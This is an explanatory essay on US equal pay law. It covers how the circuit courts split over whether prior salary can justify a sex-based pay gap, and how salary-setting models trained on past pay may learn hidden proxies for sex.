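# When Is a Pay Factor Neutral? Prior Pay, Equal Pay Law and the Proxies a Model Learns

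## What does equal pay law ask of a pay factor, and what is a proxy?

The Equal Pay Act of 1963, a US federal law, requires employers to pay men and women the same wage for equal work, with four exceptions. Three are specific and cover seniority, merit and output. The fourth excuses a pay difference based on "any other factor other than sex", and Seyfarth's *2026 Developments In Equal Pay Litigation* (2026), a law firm survey, reports that lawsuits most often depend on this defence. Federal appeals courts have long disagreed on whether prior pay, meaning what a person earned in an earlier job, counts as such a factor. When employers set pay with statistical models trained on past salaries, the dispute extends to the data the models use and the intermediate quantities they compute.

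Suppose an employer offers every new hire their last salary plus 5%, regardless of sex. A woman who earned $60,000 gets $63,000, and a man who earned $75,000 gets $78,750 for the same job. She still earns 80% of what he does, because a uniform percentage raise preserves the ratio between their salaries, and the gap in dollars grows from $15,000 to $15,750. Fresno County's education office in California used a rule like this, which led to *Rizo v. Yovino*, a lawsuit decided by a federal appeals court (Christen, 2020). If the woman's earlier employer paid her less because of her sex, the rule carries that difference into her new salary, even though the new employer never considers her sex. The rule has the same effect if she earned less because she worked in a cheaper town.

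### How an Equal Pay Act claim works

Congress added the Act to the Fair Labor Standards Act, the 1938 minimum wage law. The *Equal Pay Act of 1963*, as published by the Department of Labor, compares the pay of men and women in the same establishment whose jobs require equal skill, effort and responsibility under similar working conditions. An employer that violates the Act must raise the lower wage, because the Act forbids it to comply by cutting anyone else's. It also owes the unpaid difference and, ordinarily, an equal amount in damages.

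The worker must first make a prima facie case by showing lower pay than someone of the other sex for equal work. The work need not be identical. Two women who taught English in the Central Bucks school district in Pennsylvania sued because they earned $98,829 and $62,751 in the 2021–22 school year, while a man who taught social studies earned $126,703. In 2025 a jury found that the work was substantially equal and awarded the women $84,000 and $81,000 in back pay. The district appealed, arguing that it should have been allowed to point to male teachers who earned less than the two women. The EEOC, which enforces the Act, supported the women in its February 2026 *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae*, arguing that one better-paid man is enough. Several appeals courts agree, although the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held in 1983 that the proper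 comparison is with the average wage of the men doing the work.

Once the worker has made that case, the employer must prove one of the four exceptions as an affirmative defence. The leading authority is the Supreme Court's *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974). Corning introduced a night shift for its glass inspectors between 1925 and 1930, when New York and Pennsylvania both barred women from working at night. The men it moved onto the shift demanded more than the women earned for the same inspection work by day. They got 53 cents an hour, while the women got 20 to 30. In 1944 a union agreement added a separate premium for night work across the plants, but the men's higher base wage remained.

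The government accepted that extra pay for night work could be a factor other than sex, but the Court agreed with the trial court that Corning had not proved that the higher base wage served as extra pay for night work. The pay difference arose because men would not work at the rates the company paid women. The majority reasoned that Corning's response to the labour market may have been sensible, but Congress had made it illegal.

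A claim has two steps, the worker's showing and then the employer's defence. Christen stressed that the worker does not have to prove at either step that the employer meant to discriminate, which lawyers call strict liability. The employer has to prove that its chosen factor does explain the gap, not merely that it could.

### Title VII, disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the broader statute. It covers hiring, firing and working conditions as well as pay, and race, colour, religion and national origin as well as sex. Its main clause forbids an employer to discriminate against any individual "because of such individual's" sex or other listed trait (set out in full in Morenoff, 2026, *Title VII's Classification Bar*).

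Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, and under Title VII the worker has to prove that causal link. Without direct evidence of motive, courts usually follow three stages: the worker shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer offers a lawful reason, and the worker then tries to show that this reason is a pretext, or cover for the real one. Under the Equal Pay Act, once a woman shows that she earns less than a man for equal work, the employer has to prove that a reason the Act allows explains the difference. If the evidence about the reason is evenly balanced, she therefore loses a disparate treatment claim but wins an Equal Pay Act claim.

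Disparate impact is a separate theory that requires no discriminatory motive. It applies to a facially neutral practice, one that makes no reference to a protected trait, if the practice disadvantages one group and the employer cannot adequately justify it. The theory comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, about a power company that required a high school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. The Court read Title VII as prohibiting practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless business necessity supports them.

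That theory is now under attack. Morenoff, who writes as an advocate against it, argues that Congress never put it into Title VII, and points out that senators added the word "intentionally" in 1964 to reassure colleagues who feared this reading. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's law firm analysis, *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and workers can still bring private suits, as Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. The Equal Pay Act's strict liability is separate, and the EEOC was defending it in the Central Bucks appeal a few months before the opinion.

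A clause in Title VII known as the Bennett Amendment makes a sex-based pay difference lawful if the Equal Pay Act authorises it. The Equal Pay Act's four exceptions therefore apply under both laws, and a worker who loses on "factor other than sex" cannot avoid that exception simply by suing under Title VII.

### A true generalisation is no defence

The Supreme Court considered the fourth exception by that route in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department's pension plan paid equal monthly benefits to men and women of the same age, seniority and salary. Women live longer on average, so the average woman's pension cost more. The department therefore required its roughly 2,000 female employees to contribute 14.84% more from their pay than comparable men. One woman had contributed $18,171.40, including interest, while a man in her position would have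 contributed $12,843.53.

The Court held the plan unlawful even though nobody disputed the statistic. Justice Stevens wrote that Title VII protects individuals, and that many women die younger than the average man. Those women took home smaller paychecks throughout their careers and would never collect the longer pension meant to make up for it. The department objected that equal contributions would force men to subsidise women. Stevens answered that group insurance always involves such subsidies, with the healthy subsidising the sick and unmarried workers subsidising the pensions of married ones.

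The department also claimed the fourth exception, arguing that its charge depended on longevity, which is a factor other than sex. The Court rejected this, quoting the judge below, "Sex is exactly what it is based on." A footnote explains that the contribution schedule separated long-lived from short-lived employees only roughly, but separated men from women perfectly. If the department had really been charging for longevity, the pattern would have been the reverse. Stevens then described a plan that does depend on longevity, in which everyone makes equal contributions and receives equal monthly benefits. Retirees who live longer would collect more in total, so women as a group would collect more than men. In the Court's view, the Equal Pay Act was meant to allow this sort of disparity.

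*Manhart* therefore bars an employer from using sex to estimate something else, however accurate the estimate. But a factor does not lose the exception's protection just because men and women differ on it on average. Stevens observed in another footnote that even "a completely neutral practice" will weigh more heavily on some group.

### What a proxy is

In the pension plan, sex stood in for lifespan. With prior pay, the worry is that a permitted quantity may stand in for sex. A proxy is a quantity that stands in for a protected trait because it carries information about that trait, meaning that knowing the quantity makes guesses about the trait more accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all applicants are women, as are 70% of those who earned less than $65,000 in their last job. A guess at an applicant's sex will be right half the time, but guessing "woman" for someone in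 the lower-paid group will be right 70% of the time. Prior pay would then carry information about sex, though far from enough to determine it.

Almost everything about a person, including height and occupation, carries a little information about their sex, so that alone cannot make a factor unlawful. The harder part of the definition is "stands in for". A factor can track sex even when the decision depends on something else the factor measures, as with a strength test for a job that consists of lifting. Much of the disagreement among courts is over whether this is true of prior pay and who has to prove it.

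### Three things "neutral" can mean

Judges who disagree about whether a pay factor is neutral are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether the rule refers to sex, why the employer chose the factor, or whether sex helped to produce the factor's values.

Wording is the easiest to check because anyone can read the rule. The 5% rule passes this check, but the pension plan in *Manhart* failed it, and the Court looked little further when it considered the exception.

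Establishing an employer's reason for a pay factor requires evidence about its decision. Four judges argued that this reason should be decisive in *Boyer v. United States* (2024), a case about the government's use of prior pay for its own staff, when they dissented from the Federal Circuit's refusal to rehear it. They read the Act's basic prohibition as ignoring motive, but thought the words "based on" in the fourth exception make it relevant. In their view, an employer that matches prior pay so that candidates will accept its offers has a reason unconnected with sex, and the inquiry should end there unless the worker can show that the reason is a pretext. They rejected the term "proxy" as a disparate-impact concept. They cited a footnote in a 2005 age discrimination case, in which the Supreme Court remarked that the Equal Pay Act bars recovery where the pay difference rests on any factor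 other than sex, reasonable or not. The remark was an aside in a case about another statute, but because it comes from the Supreme Court, it makes it harder to argue for excluding a factor because of its effects.

The question prior pay raises most sharply is that of origin, because another employer set the figure. The dissenters had a good textual argument against asking it. Congress protected seniority systems by name in 1963, knowing that they would favour men, who had been let into many jobs earlier. The phrase "any *other* factor other than sex" implies that seniority is a factor other than sex, whatever its history.

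Corning Glass best shows that a pay rule can be discriminatory without mentioning sex. In 1969 the company moved all new inspectors to a single base wage but let people hired before that date keep a higher "red circle" rate when they worked nights. The rule referred to hiring date and shift, not to sex. The Court held that it continued the old violation because the protected rate was the discriminatory wage under a new name. How far this holding extends is open to argument, because Corning was preserving a difference it had created itself, whereas an employer that relies on prior pay usually takes a figure set by another employer and may not know how it was set.

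### When a model sets the pay

A pay model is a formula with adjustable numbers. Its inputs are data about each person, such as prior pay, job title and years of experience, and its output might be a recommended salary. To build one, developers collect training data, for example the records of 10,000 past employees with the salary each received. A program then adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs come close to those salaries.

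Most models do this in stages. A small one might first combine experience and qualifications into a single score, then combine that score with prior pay. The score is an internal representation, a quantity the model computes from its inputs on the way to its output. A large neural network computes thousands or millions of these unnamed quantities. Its developers decide how many there are, and training determines what each one measures.

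A model's inputs are easy to check for neutral wording. If a developer deletes the column that records sex, the remaining list is facially neutral. An internal representation is a number with no wording to check, and a model can produce one that closely tracks sex by combining inputs that each look neutral.

The employer's reason is also harder to identify when pay is set with a model. People decided to use the model and chose its inputs and the salaries it should imitate, but they did not choose how much weight prior pay would receive. Training set that weight because it brought the outputs closer to past salaries. An intent standard like the one the *Boyer* dissenters favoured would have to rely on the choices people did make, and those may all have been well meant.

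When a model recommends pay, it matters where its inputs came from, as it does for prior pay under the 5% rule, and also where the salaries in its training data came from. The employer will often have set those salaries itself, perhaps by the 5% rule, which puts it closer to Corning's position than an employer that only asks an applicant for her last salary. A model that fits discriminatory salaries well will tend to recommend them again.

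The footnote in *Manhart* suggests assessing an unlabeled quantity by comparing how sharply it separates men from women with how sharply it separates people by whatever is supposed to justify the pay. The Court could make that comparison by looking at a contribution schedule with one rate for women and another for men. For a model's internal representation, someone has to measure both separations.

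## How have US courts answered whether prior pay is a factor other than sex?

Each regional federal appeals court covers a group of states, called a circuit, and its reading of the Equal Pay Act binds only the courts there. These courts have adopted three rules on prior pay. The Ninth Circuit never accepts it as a defence. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, accepts it unless there is evidence that discrimination shaped the earlier salary. Several others accept it only when the employer can also point to something besides prior pay. Judges on all sides cite *Corning Glass* but disagree about how much it decided.

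### What *Corning Glass* settled about the market

Corning paid its male night inspectors more because men would not work for the rate it paid women. The Supreme Court rejected this justification by five votes to three. Lawyers later used the name "market force theory" for the rejected argument that an employer may pay women less because they are willing to work for less.

According to a footnote in the opinion, Corning had recruited most of the night inspectors from its blowing room, where the lowest wage was 48 cents an hour and a man could earn incentive pay on top. The men demanded more than the women got partly because they were already earning more, so their 53 cents partly reflected their prior pay. There was also some evidence that they wanted extra money for doing what they regarded as "women's work". The Court treated the whole difference as a product of the job market and did not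 accept it as a justification.

Fresno County applied its 5% rule to everyone, while Corning had separate rates for women and men. Courts that exclude prior pay see a uniform rule like Fresno's as an indirect form of the market force theory. Courts that allow it answer that an employer who would match anyone's salary is not taking advantage of women.

### Never a defence: *Rizo v. Yovino*

Aileen Rizo had taught mathematics since 1996 and held two master's degrees when Fresno County's education office hired her as a mathematics consultant in 2009. The County set starting pay by adding 5% to a new employee's previous salary. Rizo's was $50,630 for 206 working days, plus $1,200 for her master's degree. Adding 5% to $50,630 gives about $53,160, less than the lowest step on the County's scale for the job, so she started on that step, at $62,133 for 196 days. In 2012 she learned that the County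 had just started a man in the same job on the ninth step, at $79,088. She was the only woman among the mathematics consultants and earned less than all the men. The County did not dispute that the work was equal, and its only defence was the 5% rule.

In *Kouba v. Allstate* (1982), the Ninth Circuit held that an employer could use prior pay if it did so reasonably and for an acceptable business reason. The court reheard Rizo's case en banc, with eleven judges instead of the usual three, to reconsider *Kouba*. The Supreme Court set aside the first en banc ruling, from 2018, because the judge who wrote it had died eleven days before it was issued and his vote could not count. Christen wrote the replacement in 2020. All eleven judges agreed that the County's defence failed, but five of them rejected the majority's rule.

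Christen started from the first "other" in the fourth exception, which covers "any *other* factor other than sex". If every factor except sex qualified, Congress would not have needed that word or separate exceptions for seniority, merit and output. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the items before it, a principle known as *ejusdem generis*. Seniority, merit and output all relate to the job, so in Christen's view the fourth exception covers only job-related factors. The Act's history supported her reading. In 1963 the House committee gave examples of acceptable factors such as shift work, heavy lifting and experience, and one sponsor of equal pay opposed a proposal to let employers pay more to heads of households with dependants.

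Prior pay then fails because it is what someone earned in a different job. Christen accepted that it can reflect education or skill, and she did not presume that discrimination had lowered any particular woman's old salary. She reasoned that once a worker has shown unequal pay for equal work, the employer must show that sex played no part in the difference. Given the long history of wage discrimination, she concluded, the employer cannot do that by pointing to a salary from another employer.

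Christen wrote that an employer whose male employee is better qualified should cite his qualifications, not his prior pay as a convenient measure of skill. Job-related experience is a complete defence by itself, so citing prior pay as a stand-in for it "adds nothing to the employer's defense".

The ruling does not forbid employers to ask about prior pay, discuss it in negotiations or use it to set a salary, but they cannot use it in court to justify a pay gap between men and women. An employer that raises its offer to win a man from a better-paid job therefore risks being sued by a woman doing the same work and having no defence. Judge McKeown, in a concurrence that two other judges joined, called this an "indefensible contradiction".

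McKeown agreed that prior pay alone is not a defence, but would have allowed it alongside factors such as education and past performance, as the EEOC's guidance then did. She argued that past pay can be evidence of achievement, as with a stockbroker who earns half his income as a bonus for outstanding results, or a manager whose employer has raised her pay repeatedly over five years. She also feared that the majority's rule would deprive women of a bargaining tool, since a woman with a high salary may want a new employer to match it.

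Judge Callahan, also joined by two colleagues, disputed that the listed exceptions are all job-related, since seniority systems reward length of service, which often has little to do with performance. She would have presumed that prior pay carries discrimination forward and let employers rebut the presumption. An employer that relied on prior pay alone could never rebut it, but one that investigated how an applicant's old salary came about and corrected any inequality it found might succeed.

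Christen replied that her colleagues never explained why a factor they agreed was suspect should become acceptable when combined with others, and that adding other factors only "waters down" whatever discrimination remains. This is a good reply to the use of a formula that mixes prior pay with experience, since an employer can count experience without prior pay. It is weaker in the stockbroker's case, because his new employer may have no other record of his results, although it could ask him for one. It does not address an employer whose reason has nothing to do with skill, such as one that pays a candidate $79,000 because he will not move for less. Christen thought *Corning Glass* had already ruled out reasons of that kind, and this is where she and the Seventh Circuit disagree most.

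### A defence unless there is evidence of taint: *Wernsing* and *Lane*

Jenny Wernsing earned $1,925 a month as a special agent before the Illinois Department of Human Services hired her as an internal investigator in 1998. The department gave recruits at least their old salary, plus a raise if the scale for the new job allowed one. Wernsing started at $2,478, the bottom of the scale and almost 30% more than her old salary. At about the same time, the department hired Charles Bingaman from a state child welfare job that paid $3,399. He started at $3,739, a raise of 10%, and so earned about 50% more than Wernsing for the same work. Annual raises would preserve that ratio until he reached the top of the scale.

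In *Wernsing v. Department of Human Services* (2005), the Seventh Circuit upheld the use of prior pay to set salaries. Judge Easterbrook wrote that the Equal Pay Act requires a reason other than sex, and that judges have no authority to demand a "good" one. He thought the Ninth Circuit had invented the "acceptable business reason" test in *Kouba* by treating the Act as though it covered disparate impact. In his view, the Act covers only disparate treatment, because discrimination is an intentional wrong, while "markets are impersonal and have no intent".

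Wernsing also argued that all market wages are discriminatory because women earn less than men on average. Easterbrook agreed that women earn less but said the average doesn't prove discrimination, since wages rise with experience and many women spend more years than men raising children. He allowed that employers in some lines of work might still discriminate, and that using their wages as a base would then violate the Act. But that had to be proved, and Wernsing had offered no evidence about the employers from which the department recruited. When she first asked for a raise, she had attributed her low salary to coming from a small nonprofit.

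The Seventh Circuit's rule is therefore narrower than the claim that prior pay is always a factor other than sex. Its weak point is the burden of proof. Easterbrook ruled for the department because the record contained no evidence about discrimination in the earlier jobs and plaintiffs bear the burden of persuasion in civil cases. But under *Corning Glass* the employer must prove the exception. The two positions are consistent only if the employer needs to prove only that it actually used prior pay, and the worker must then prove that the prior pay was itself based on sex.

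The Seventh Circuit's *Lane v. Stericycle, Inc.* (2025) shows how far this rule protects employers and where the protection stops. Stericycle, a waste disposal company, reorganised its sales department in 2021 and created a post called key account director. It transferred seven men into the post at their existing salaries, which ranged from $101,711 to $142,000. It promoted two other men and gave them raises, Roni Patel from $71,487 to $98,000 and Robert Austin from $100,900 to $110,990. It also promoted Cheryl Lane, who earned $92,784, and Adrienne Hause, who earned $95,026. Lane, Hause and two other women complained about their pay on December 6, and the company then raised all four salaries to $98,000.

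The defence succeeded without a trial for the seven transferred men. Stericycle had kept them on their existing salaries, and the women had no evidence that those salaries were discriminatory. The court added that an employer has an ordinary reason not to cut someone's pay on a transfer. Because Stericycle itself had set these salaries, the women could at least have sought evidence about them from the company they were suing. Such evidence is harder for a worker to get when a colleague's earlier salary was set by another firm.

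For the two promoted men, the defence failed at this stage. Stericycle claimed that everyone it promoted received a raise, but it could not tell the court when it had promoted the women. A jury could conclude that Lane and Hause were already doing the job at their old salaries when they complained, and that they got raises only because they complained. The court also found that even if every promotion brought a raise, that would not explain why Austin ended up at $110,990 and the women at $98,000.

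Austin's raise was exactly 10%. A consistent rule of prior pay plus 10% would have given Lane about $102,060 and Hause about $104,530, in each case more than she received.

### The reason must in fact explain the difference

The Seventh Circuit was applying a requirement that courts share even where they disagree about prior pay. Under all four exceptions, the employer must have made the payment "pursuant to" the reason it gives. Several appeals courts have concluded from those words that an employer cannot defend itself with a reason it thought of afterwards.

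In a 2018 case from the Fourth Circuit, which covers the states from Maryland to South Carolina, Maryland's insurance regulator had placed women and men on different steps of the state's salary scale. As Christen recounts the decision, the agency could not rely only on the scale making no reference to sex. It needed evidence that job-related distinctions had in fact led it to choose those steps for those people.

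*Lane* also applies the requirement to the size of the gap. Suppose a man earns $12,000 more than a woman in the same job and has one more year of experience, and the employer normally pays $1,000 for each year. Experience is a factor other than sex, and the employer used it, but it accounts for only $1,000 of the gap. Under the Seventh Circuit's reasoning, the employer must still explain the other $11,000.

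### A defence only with something more: *Irby*, *Riser* and *Balmer*

The Sixth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits take a middle position. Its earliest full statement comes from a case in Monroe County, Georgia, where Barbara Irby was the only woman among the sheriff's six criminal investigators. Two of the others, Robert Jones and Ronald Evans, had worked in the same division since 1983, but the city of Forsyth employed them and set their pay. When the city ended that arrangement in 1989, both men joined the county at $23,987.50, while Irby earned $15,757 that year. By 1993 she earned $18,519.80 and each of them earned $27,868.10.

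In *Irby v. Bittick* (1995), a county defended paying two men more than Irby by pointing to what the city had paid them. The Eleventh Circuit held that prior pay alone was not a defence, agreeing with the trial judge that otherwise the exception "would swallow up the rule". The county had also not needed to match the city's wages, since it never discussed salary with the men before putting them on the payroll, and one of them thought he would have accepted a cut to keep the job. But the court allowed an employer to rely on prior pay together with experience, and the two men had spent about five more years in the division than Irby. The county won without a trial.

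This reasoning explains the size of the gap poorly. According to the sheriff, the county had mistakenly included the men's overtime from the previous year in their new base salary. Experience may explain why they earned more than Irby, but it does not explain the part of the gap that came from the overtime error, which the county would probably have had to account for separately under the reasoning in *Lane*. Judge Carnes, dissenting in part in the Eleventh Circuit's *Irby v. Bittick*, thought the sheriff's own testimony would allow a jury to find that the gap came from the men's earlier salaries and not from any difference in experience.

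The other two circuits state similar rules. In *Balmer v. HCA* (2005), the Sixth Circuit allowed an employer to consider a recruit's prior pay as long as that was not its only justification for a disparity. The final decision-maker there had concluded that the man had more relevant industry experience. In *Riser v. QEP Energy* (2015), the Tenth Circuit also held that prior pay alone cannot justify a gap, though it accepted that an employer may raise its offer to a candidate who turns down a lower one.

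McKeown read these cases as allowing employers to consider prior pay along with other factors. Christen wrote that the court in each case relied on the other factor, usually experience, to excuse the pay difference. If she is right, prior pay did not affect the results, and the employers would also have won under her rule.

### *Boyer v. United States* and its two routes

The most developed version of the middle position comes from the Federal Circuit, which hears certain claims against the US government nationwide. Leslie Boyer, a clinical pharmacist, joined a veterans' hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2015 at $115,364, slightly more than the $115,003 she had been earning. Six months later the hospital hired a man who had been earning $130,000 to do the same work at $126,223. Both started well above the grade's minimum salary of $96,133. Boyer pointed out that she had seven more years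 of experience since her doctorate, while the government pointed to the man's additional master's degree.

The government had won in the trial court by arguing that prior pay alone was enough to justify a pay difference. In March 2024 three judges of the Federal Circuit reversed. They wrote that an earlier salary often acts as "a proxy for the sex of the worker", and that when it does, it cannot also be a factor other than sex. Under the ruling, an employer can defend itself by proving that the prior pay was not itself a result of sex discrimination, or by showing that it considered prior pay together with another factor unrelated to sex, such as education.

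The judges defended the second route by reasoning that if the man has more experience than the woman, that difference probably explains why he earned more in his last job as well. The other factor is then evidence of why his prior pay was higher. This is a better justification than *Irby* offered, but it holds only when the other factor favours the higher-paid person and is large enough to account for the gap between the earlier salaries. A man with one more certificate than a woman may still have earned more at his old firm because of his sex.

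The court sent the case back for the trial judge to determine how the hospital had set the salaries. The official who chose the candidates had testified that she treated everyone the same, without regard to anything special except "their current pay stubs". Another member of the hiring board described salary setting as "an algorithm" that also considered years of service and publications, though she called current pay the biggest factor. If the judge found that the hospital had considered other factors, he would have to explain in detail how specific differences in experience or credentials, together with prior pay, produced the gap. If the hospital had relied on prior pay alone, the government would get a chance to prove that the earlier salaries were not based on sex.

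The court left to future cases how an employer could prove that. Callahan's opinion in *Rizo* suggests, following the EEOC's 1997 guidance on sports coaches, that the employer find out from the previous employer how it set the salary and check that the figure reflects the person's ability. A salary from a published scale that pays everyone by grade and length of service would presumably be the easiest to defend. In January 2024 the government's personnel office barred federal agencies from considering salaries earned outside federal service but still let them consider earlier federal pay, reasoning that structured pay systems leave less room for discrimination. *Urban v. United States* (2025), which one guide lists as a Federal Circuit ruling, is a decision of the Court of Federal Claims, the trial court whose ruling the Federal Circuit reversed in *Boyer*, so it cannot settle the question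 of proof for the Federal Circuit.

The first route in *Boyer* is closer to the Seventh Circuit's rule than the two courts' language suggests. Both would reject a prior salary that discrimination had lowered and accept one that it had not. They differ when nobody can show whether discrimination lowered the salary, which is probably most cases, since an old salary seldom comes with a record of how it was set. The employer then wins in Illinois, while the worker wins in federal employment.

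### The dissenters' case against *Boyer*

Two weeks later the full Federal Circuit voted against rehearing the case. Four of the eleven judges who took part dissented, arguing that the employer's reason should decide the matter and that the word "proxy" belongs to disparate impact law. They cited *Corning Glass*, in which the Supreme Court examined whether Corning's higher wage was "in fact intended" as payment for night work, which is a question about purpose.

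The dissenting Federal Circuit judges also compared prior pay to the veterans' preference in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans preference for state jobs, and nearly all veterans were men, partly because the armed forces had restricted the enlistment of women. The Supreme Court upheld the preference because the state had adopted it despite its effect on women, not because of it. The parallel is close because in both cases an employer uses a neutral fact about a person that another institution's discrimination may have shaped. But Feeney sued under the Constitution, which required her to prove a discriminatory purpose, while a worker suing under the Equal Pay Act does not have to prove one.

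The dissenters' argument from seniority, which Congress protected although it favoured men, is harder to answer. Both sides relied on the first "other" in the fourth exception. Christen used it to confine the exception to factors that resemble seniority, while the dissenters used it to show that a factor can resemble seniority and still carry an old disadvantage forward. Christen replied that seniority rewards experience on the job, which prior pay does not necessarily do. That distinguishes the two factors, but it does not answer the dissenters' point that Congress tolerated some inherited inequality.

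The dissenters also thought there was too little evidence for calling prior pay a proxy. The panel had cited figures such as the 84 cents that women working full time earned in 2021 for every dollar men earned. Those figures compare all women with all men, in every occupation, whereas the Act concerns people doing the same job. The panel replied that the government had not disputed the connection and had itself asserted it when it changed its hiring rules. That concession is enough to decide one case, but it is weak support for a presumption about all employers. Whether prior pay does carry discrimination forward is a question for labour economics.

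The dissenters also made an argument that applied only to federal employment. In 1966, three years after the Equal Pay Act, Congress authorised agencies to start a recruit above the minimum salary in view of "existing pay" or unusual qualifications, and regulations under that law let agencies rely on prior pay alone. The dissenters doubted that the same Congress regarded this as sex discrimination. The panel replied that the 1966 law only permits agencies to consider prior pay and does not deal with equal pay. The Equal Pay Act did not cover federal employees until 1974, when the Senate committee intended the government to meet the standards it imposed on private firms.

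The dissent is strongest in its attack on the two routes, which the dissenting judges called "Plus One" and "Impossible Burden". They did not see how a second factor could remove the taint if discrimination so often taints prior pay, and the panel had not determined how much weight each factor could carry. Christen had made the same objection to her colleagues in *Rizo*. She concluded that prior pay should never be a defence, while the dissenters concluded that the presumption against it was wrong.

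They called the other route impossible because an employer cannot see how a different employer set its salaries, which the government's personnel office had acknowledged. Even if the previous employer was another federal agency, such as the Department of Defense, the hospital would need its old hiring records and would have to decide how far back to look, since the person probably came from a private job before that. The government also faced claims from an unknown number of its 1.5 million employees on the standard federal pay scale. If an agency had matched one man's salary ten years earlier, every woman who had earned less than him for the same work since then could seek two years' back pay and a permanent raise. Men could sue over a highly paid woman in the same way.

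The panel had already said that the employer must prove both parts of the exception, that pay was based on a factor and that the factor was "other than sex". An employer that shows only that it used prior pay has proved the first part and assumed the second. Another firm's records are hard to get, but if the employer does not have to obtain them, the worker does, and she has less money and no hiring relationship with the firm. An employer can avoid the problem in future by paying for qualifications it can document, but it cannot do that for salaries it set years ago, so the dissenters' complaint is strongest for agencies that followed a regulation expressly allowing prior pay alone.

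Their reading of *Corning Glass* also leaves a gap. They acknowledged that Corning's violation continued because its policy had originated in sex discrimination that it never adequately remedied. They therefore accepted that a wage's origin matters when the employer's own discrimination produced it, but rejected making an employer answer for a wage that originated with someone else.

### The Second, Fourth and Eighth Circuits

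The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, has since rejected Christen's reading of the exception without deciding whether prior pay is a factor other than sex. Anita Eisenhauer, a professor at the Culinary Institute of America, earned $111,263 in 2019, while a male colleague with a similar course load earned $118,080. She had started at $50,000 in 2002 and he had started at $70,000 in 2008, and the union agreement then gave everyone the same annual percentage raise. She argued that the pay plan could not be a defence because it produced a difference unconnected with the work. She did not claim that her starting salary was discriminatory.

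In the Second Circuit's *Eisenhauer v. Culinary Institute of America* (2023), the majority held that a factor need not be job-related. It answered the argument from the first "other" by reading the word to mean "additional", so that the phrase covers every factor beyond the three listed ones, except sex. The majority also denied that the listed factors are all job-related, because under a seniority system a person who has worked for an employer twice as long as a colleague may earn more even if the colleague has spent twice as long in the job they now share. It said the Ninth Circuit had misread *Aldrich v. Randolph Central School District*, a 1992 Second Circuit decision about a school district that paid its "custodians" more than its "cleaners". According to the majority, *Aldrich* required a job-related justification only for job classification systems, not for every pay factor. The Supreme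 Court had declined to review *Aldrich*, over the dissent of three justices.

Prior pay could still fail as a defense in the Second Circuit. The majority said that factors based on sex include those that "unintentionally mask" pay discrimination and differences that perpetuate the effects of an employer's historic discrimination. A lawyer could argue that a salary based on pay from a discriminatory former employer fits either description. Chief Judge Livingston, who agreed that Eisenhauer's federal claim failed, would have kept the older requirement that the factor have a legitimate business-related reason.

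In *Spencer v. Virginia State University* (2019), the university paid administrators who returned to teaching nine-twelfths of their administrative salary, and the Fourth Circuit accepted this as an explanation unconnected with sex. The Eighth Circuit, in the upper Midwest and Arkansas, decides case by case. Seyfarth's *Developments In Equal Pay Litigation* (2024) quotes its reasoning in *Taylor v. White* (2003), where the judges thought that testing an employer's reasonableness would "unnecessarily narrow" the exception. In *Drum v. Leeson Electric* (2009), the same court stressed that it examines the record carefully to ensure that employers do not use prior pay to bring back the market force theory.

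Judges have disagreed about how to classify these three circuits. Christen and McKeown wrote before *Eisenhauer*, so they were interpreting *Aldrich* when they classified the Second Circuit.

| Circuit | Christen, for the *Rizo* majority | McKeown, concurring in *Rizo* | Federal Circuit in *Boyer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Accepts only job-related factors | Accepts prior pay if the employer proves a business-related reason | Not classified |
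| Fourth | Has favoured prior pay only in a passing remark | Always accepts prior pay | Accepts prior pay alone |
| Eighth | Has no fixed rule | Close to the Tenth and Eleventh | Accepts prior pay after checking for the market force theory |

In *Wernsing*, the Seventh Circuit counted the Eighth Circuit as agreeing with it. One source of the confusion is that few of these cases depended on a salary from an unrelated employer. In *Spencer*, and for the seven transferred men in *Lane*, the employer carried over salaries that it had paid itself, and in *Eisenhauer* nobody challenged the starting salaries. *Rizo* is the clearest example of a court deciding whether a salary from another employer can, by itself, justify unequal pay. Counting circuits is therefore a poor way to predict how a court would rule on a case like *Rizo*.

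## Does prior pay in fact carry past sex discrimination forward?

The case against prior pay depends on two factual claims: that sex discrimination lowered many women's earlier salaries, and that new employers pass the difference on. Economists have studied both and have better evidence for the second.

### How long a pay gap lasts

In a hypothetical example, two equally qualified people earn $50,000 and $55,000, and each new employer pays them 5% more than their last salary. After one move they earn $52,500 and $57,750, so the gap grows from $5,000 to $5,250. After three moves it is about $5,788, though it remains 10% of the lower salary.

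Now suppose each new employer sets pay halfway between prior pay and a common rate for the job, say $60,000, with no raise on top. After the first move, the two people earn $55,000 and $57,500, which halves the gap to $2,500. The gap is $1,250 after the second move and $625 after the third.

If each new employer multiplies any difference in prior pay by *w*, a $5,000 gap becomes $5,000 × *w*ⁿ after *n* moves. *w* is 1.05 under the 5% rule and 0.5 under the mixed rule. The gap shrinks whenever *w* is below 1, but the lower-paid person loses money in the meantime. If each of the three new jobs lasts three years at a fixed salary, she loses about $13,100 in total under the mixed rule and about $49,700 under the 5% rule.

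The arithmetic shows that a gap can persist, but not that the gap was discriminatory to begin with.

### How much of the gap could be discrimination

Economists usually approach that question by decomposing the pay gap. They estimate how much each characteristic adds to pay, then calculate how much of the gap comes from men and women differing in those characteristics. If each year of experience adds 2% to pay and men have three more years on average, experience explains about 6 percentage points of the gap. The unexplained part is what remains after accounting for all the measured characteristics.

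*The Gender Wage Gap* (Blau and Kahn, 2017) is the standard decomposition of the gap in the United States and uses household survey data from 1980 to 2010. Our World in Data charts its results for 2010 in *Decomposition of the gender wage gap, 2010*. Occupation accounted for 32.9% of the gap, industry for 17.6% and experience for 14.1%. Education accounted for −5.9%, because women's education alone would have put their pay ahead of men's. The unexplained part was 38%.

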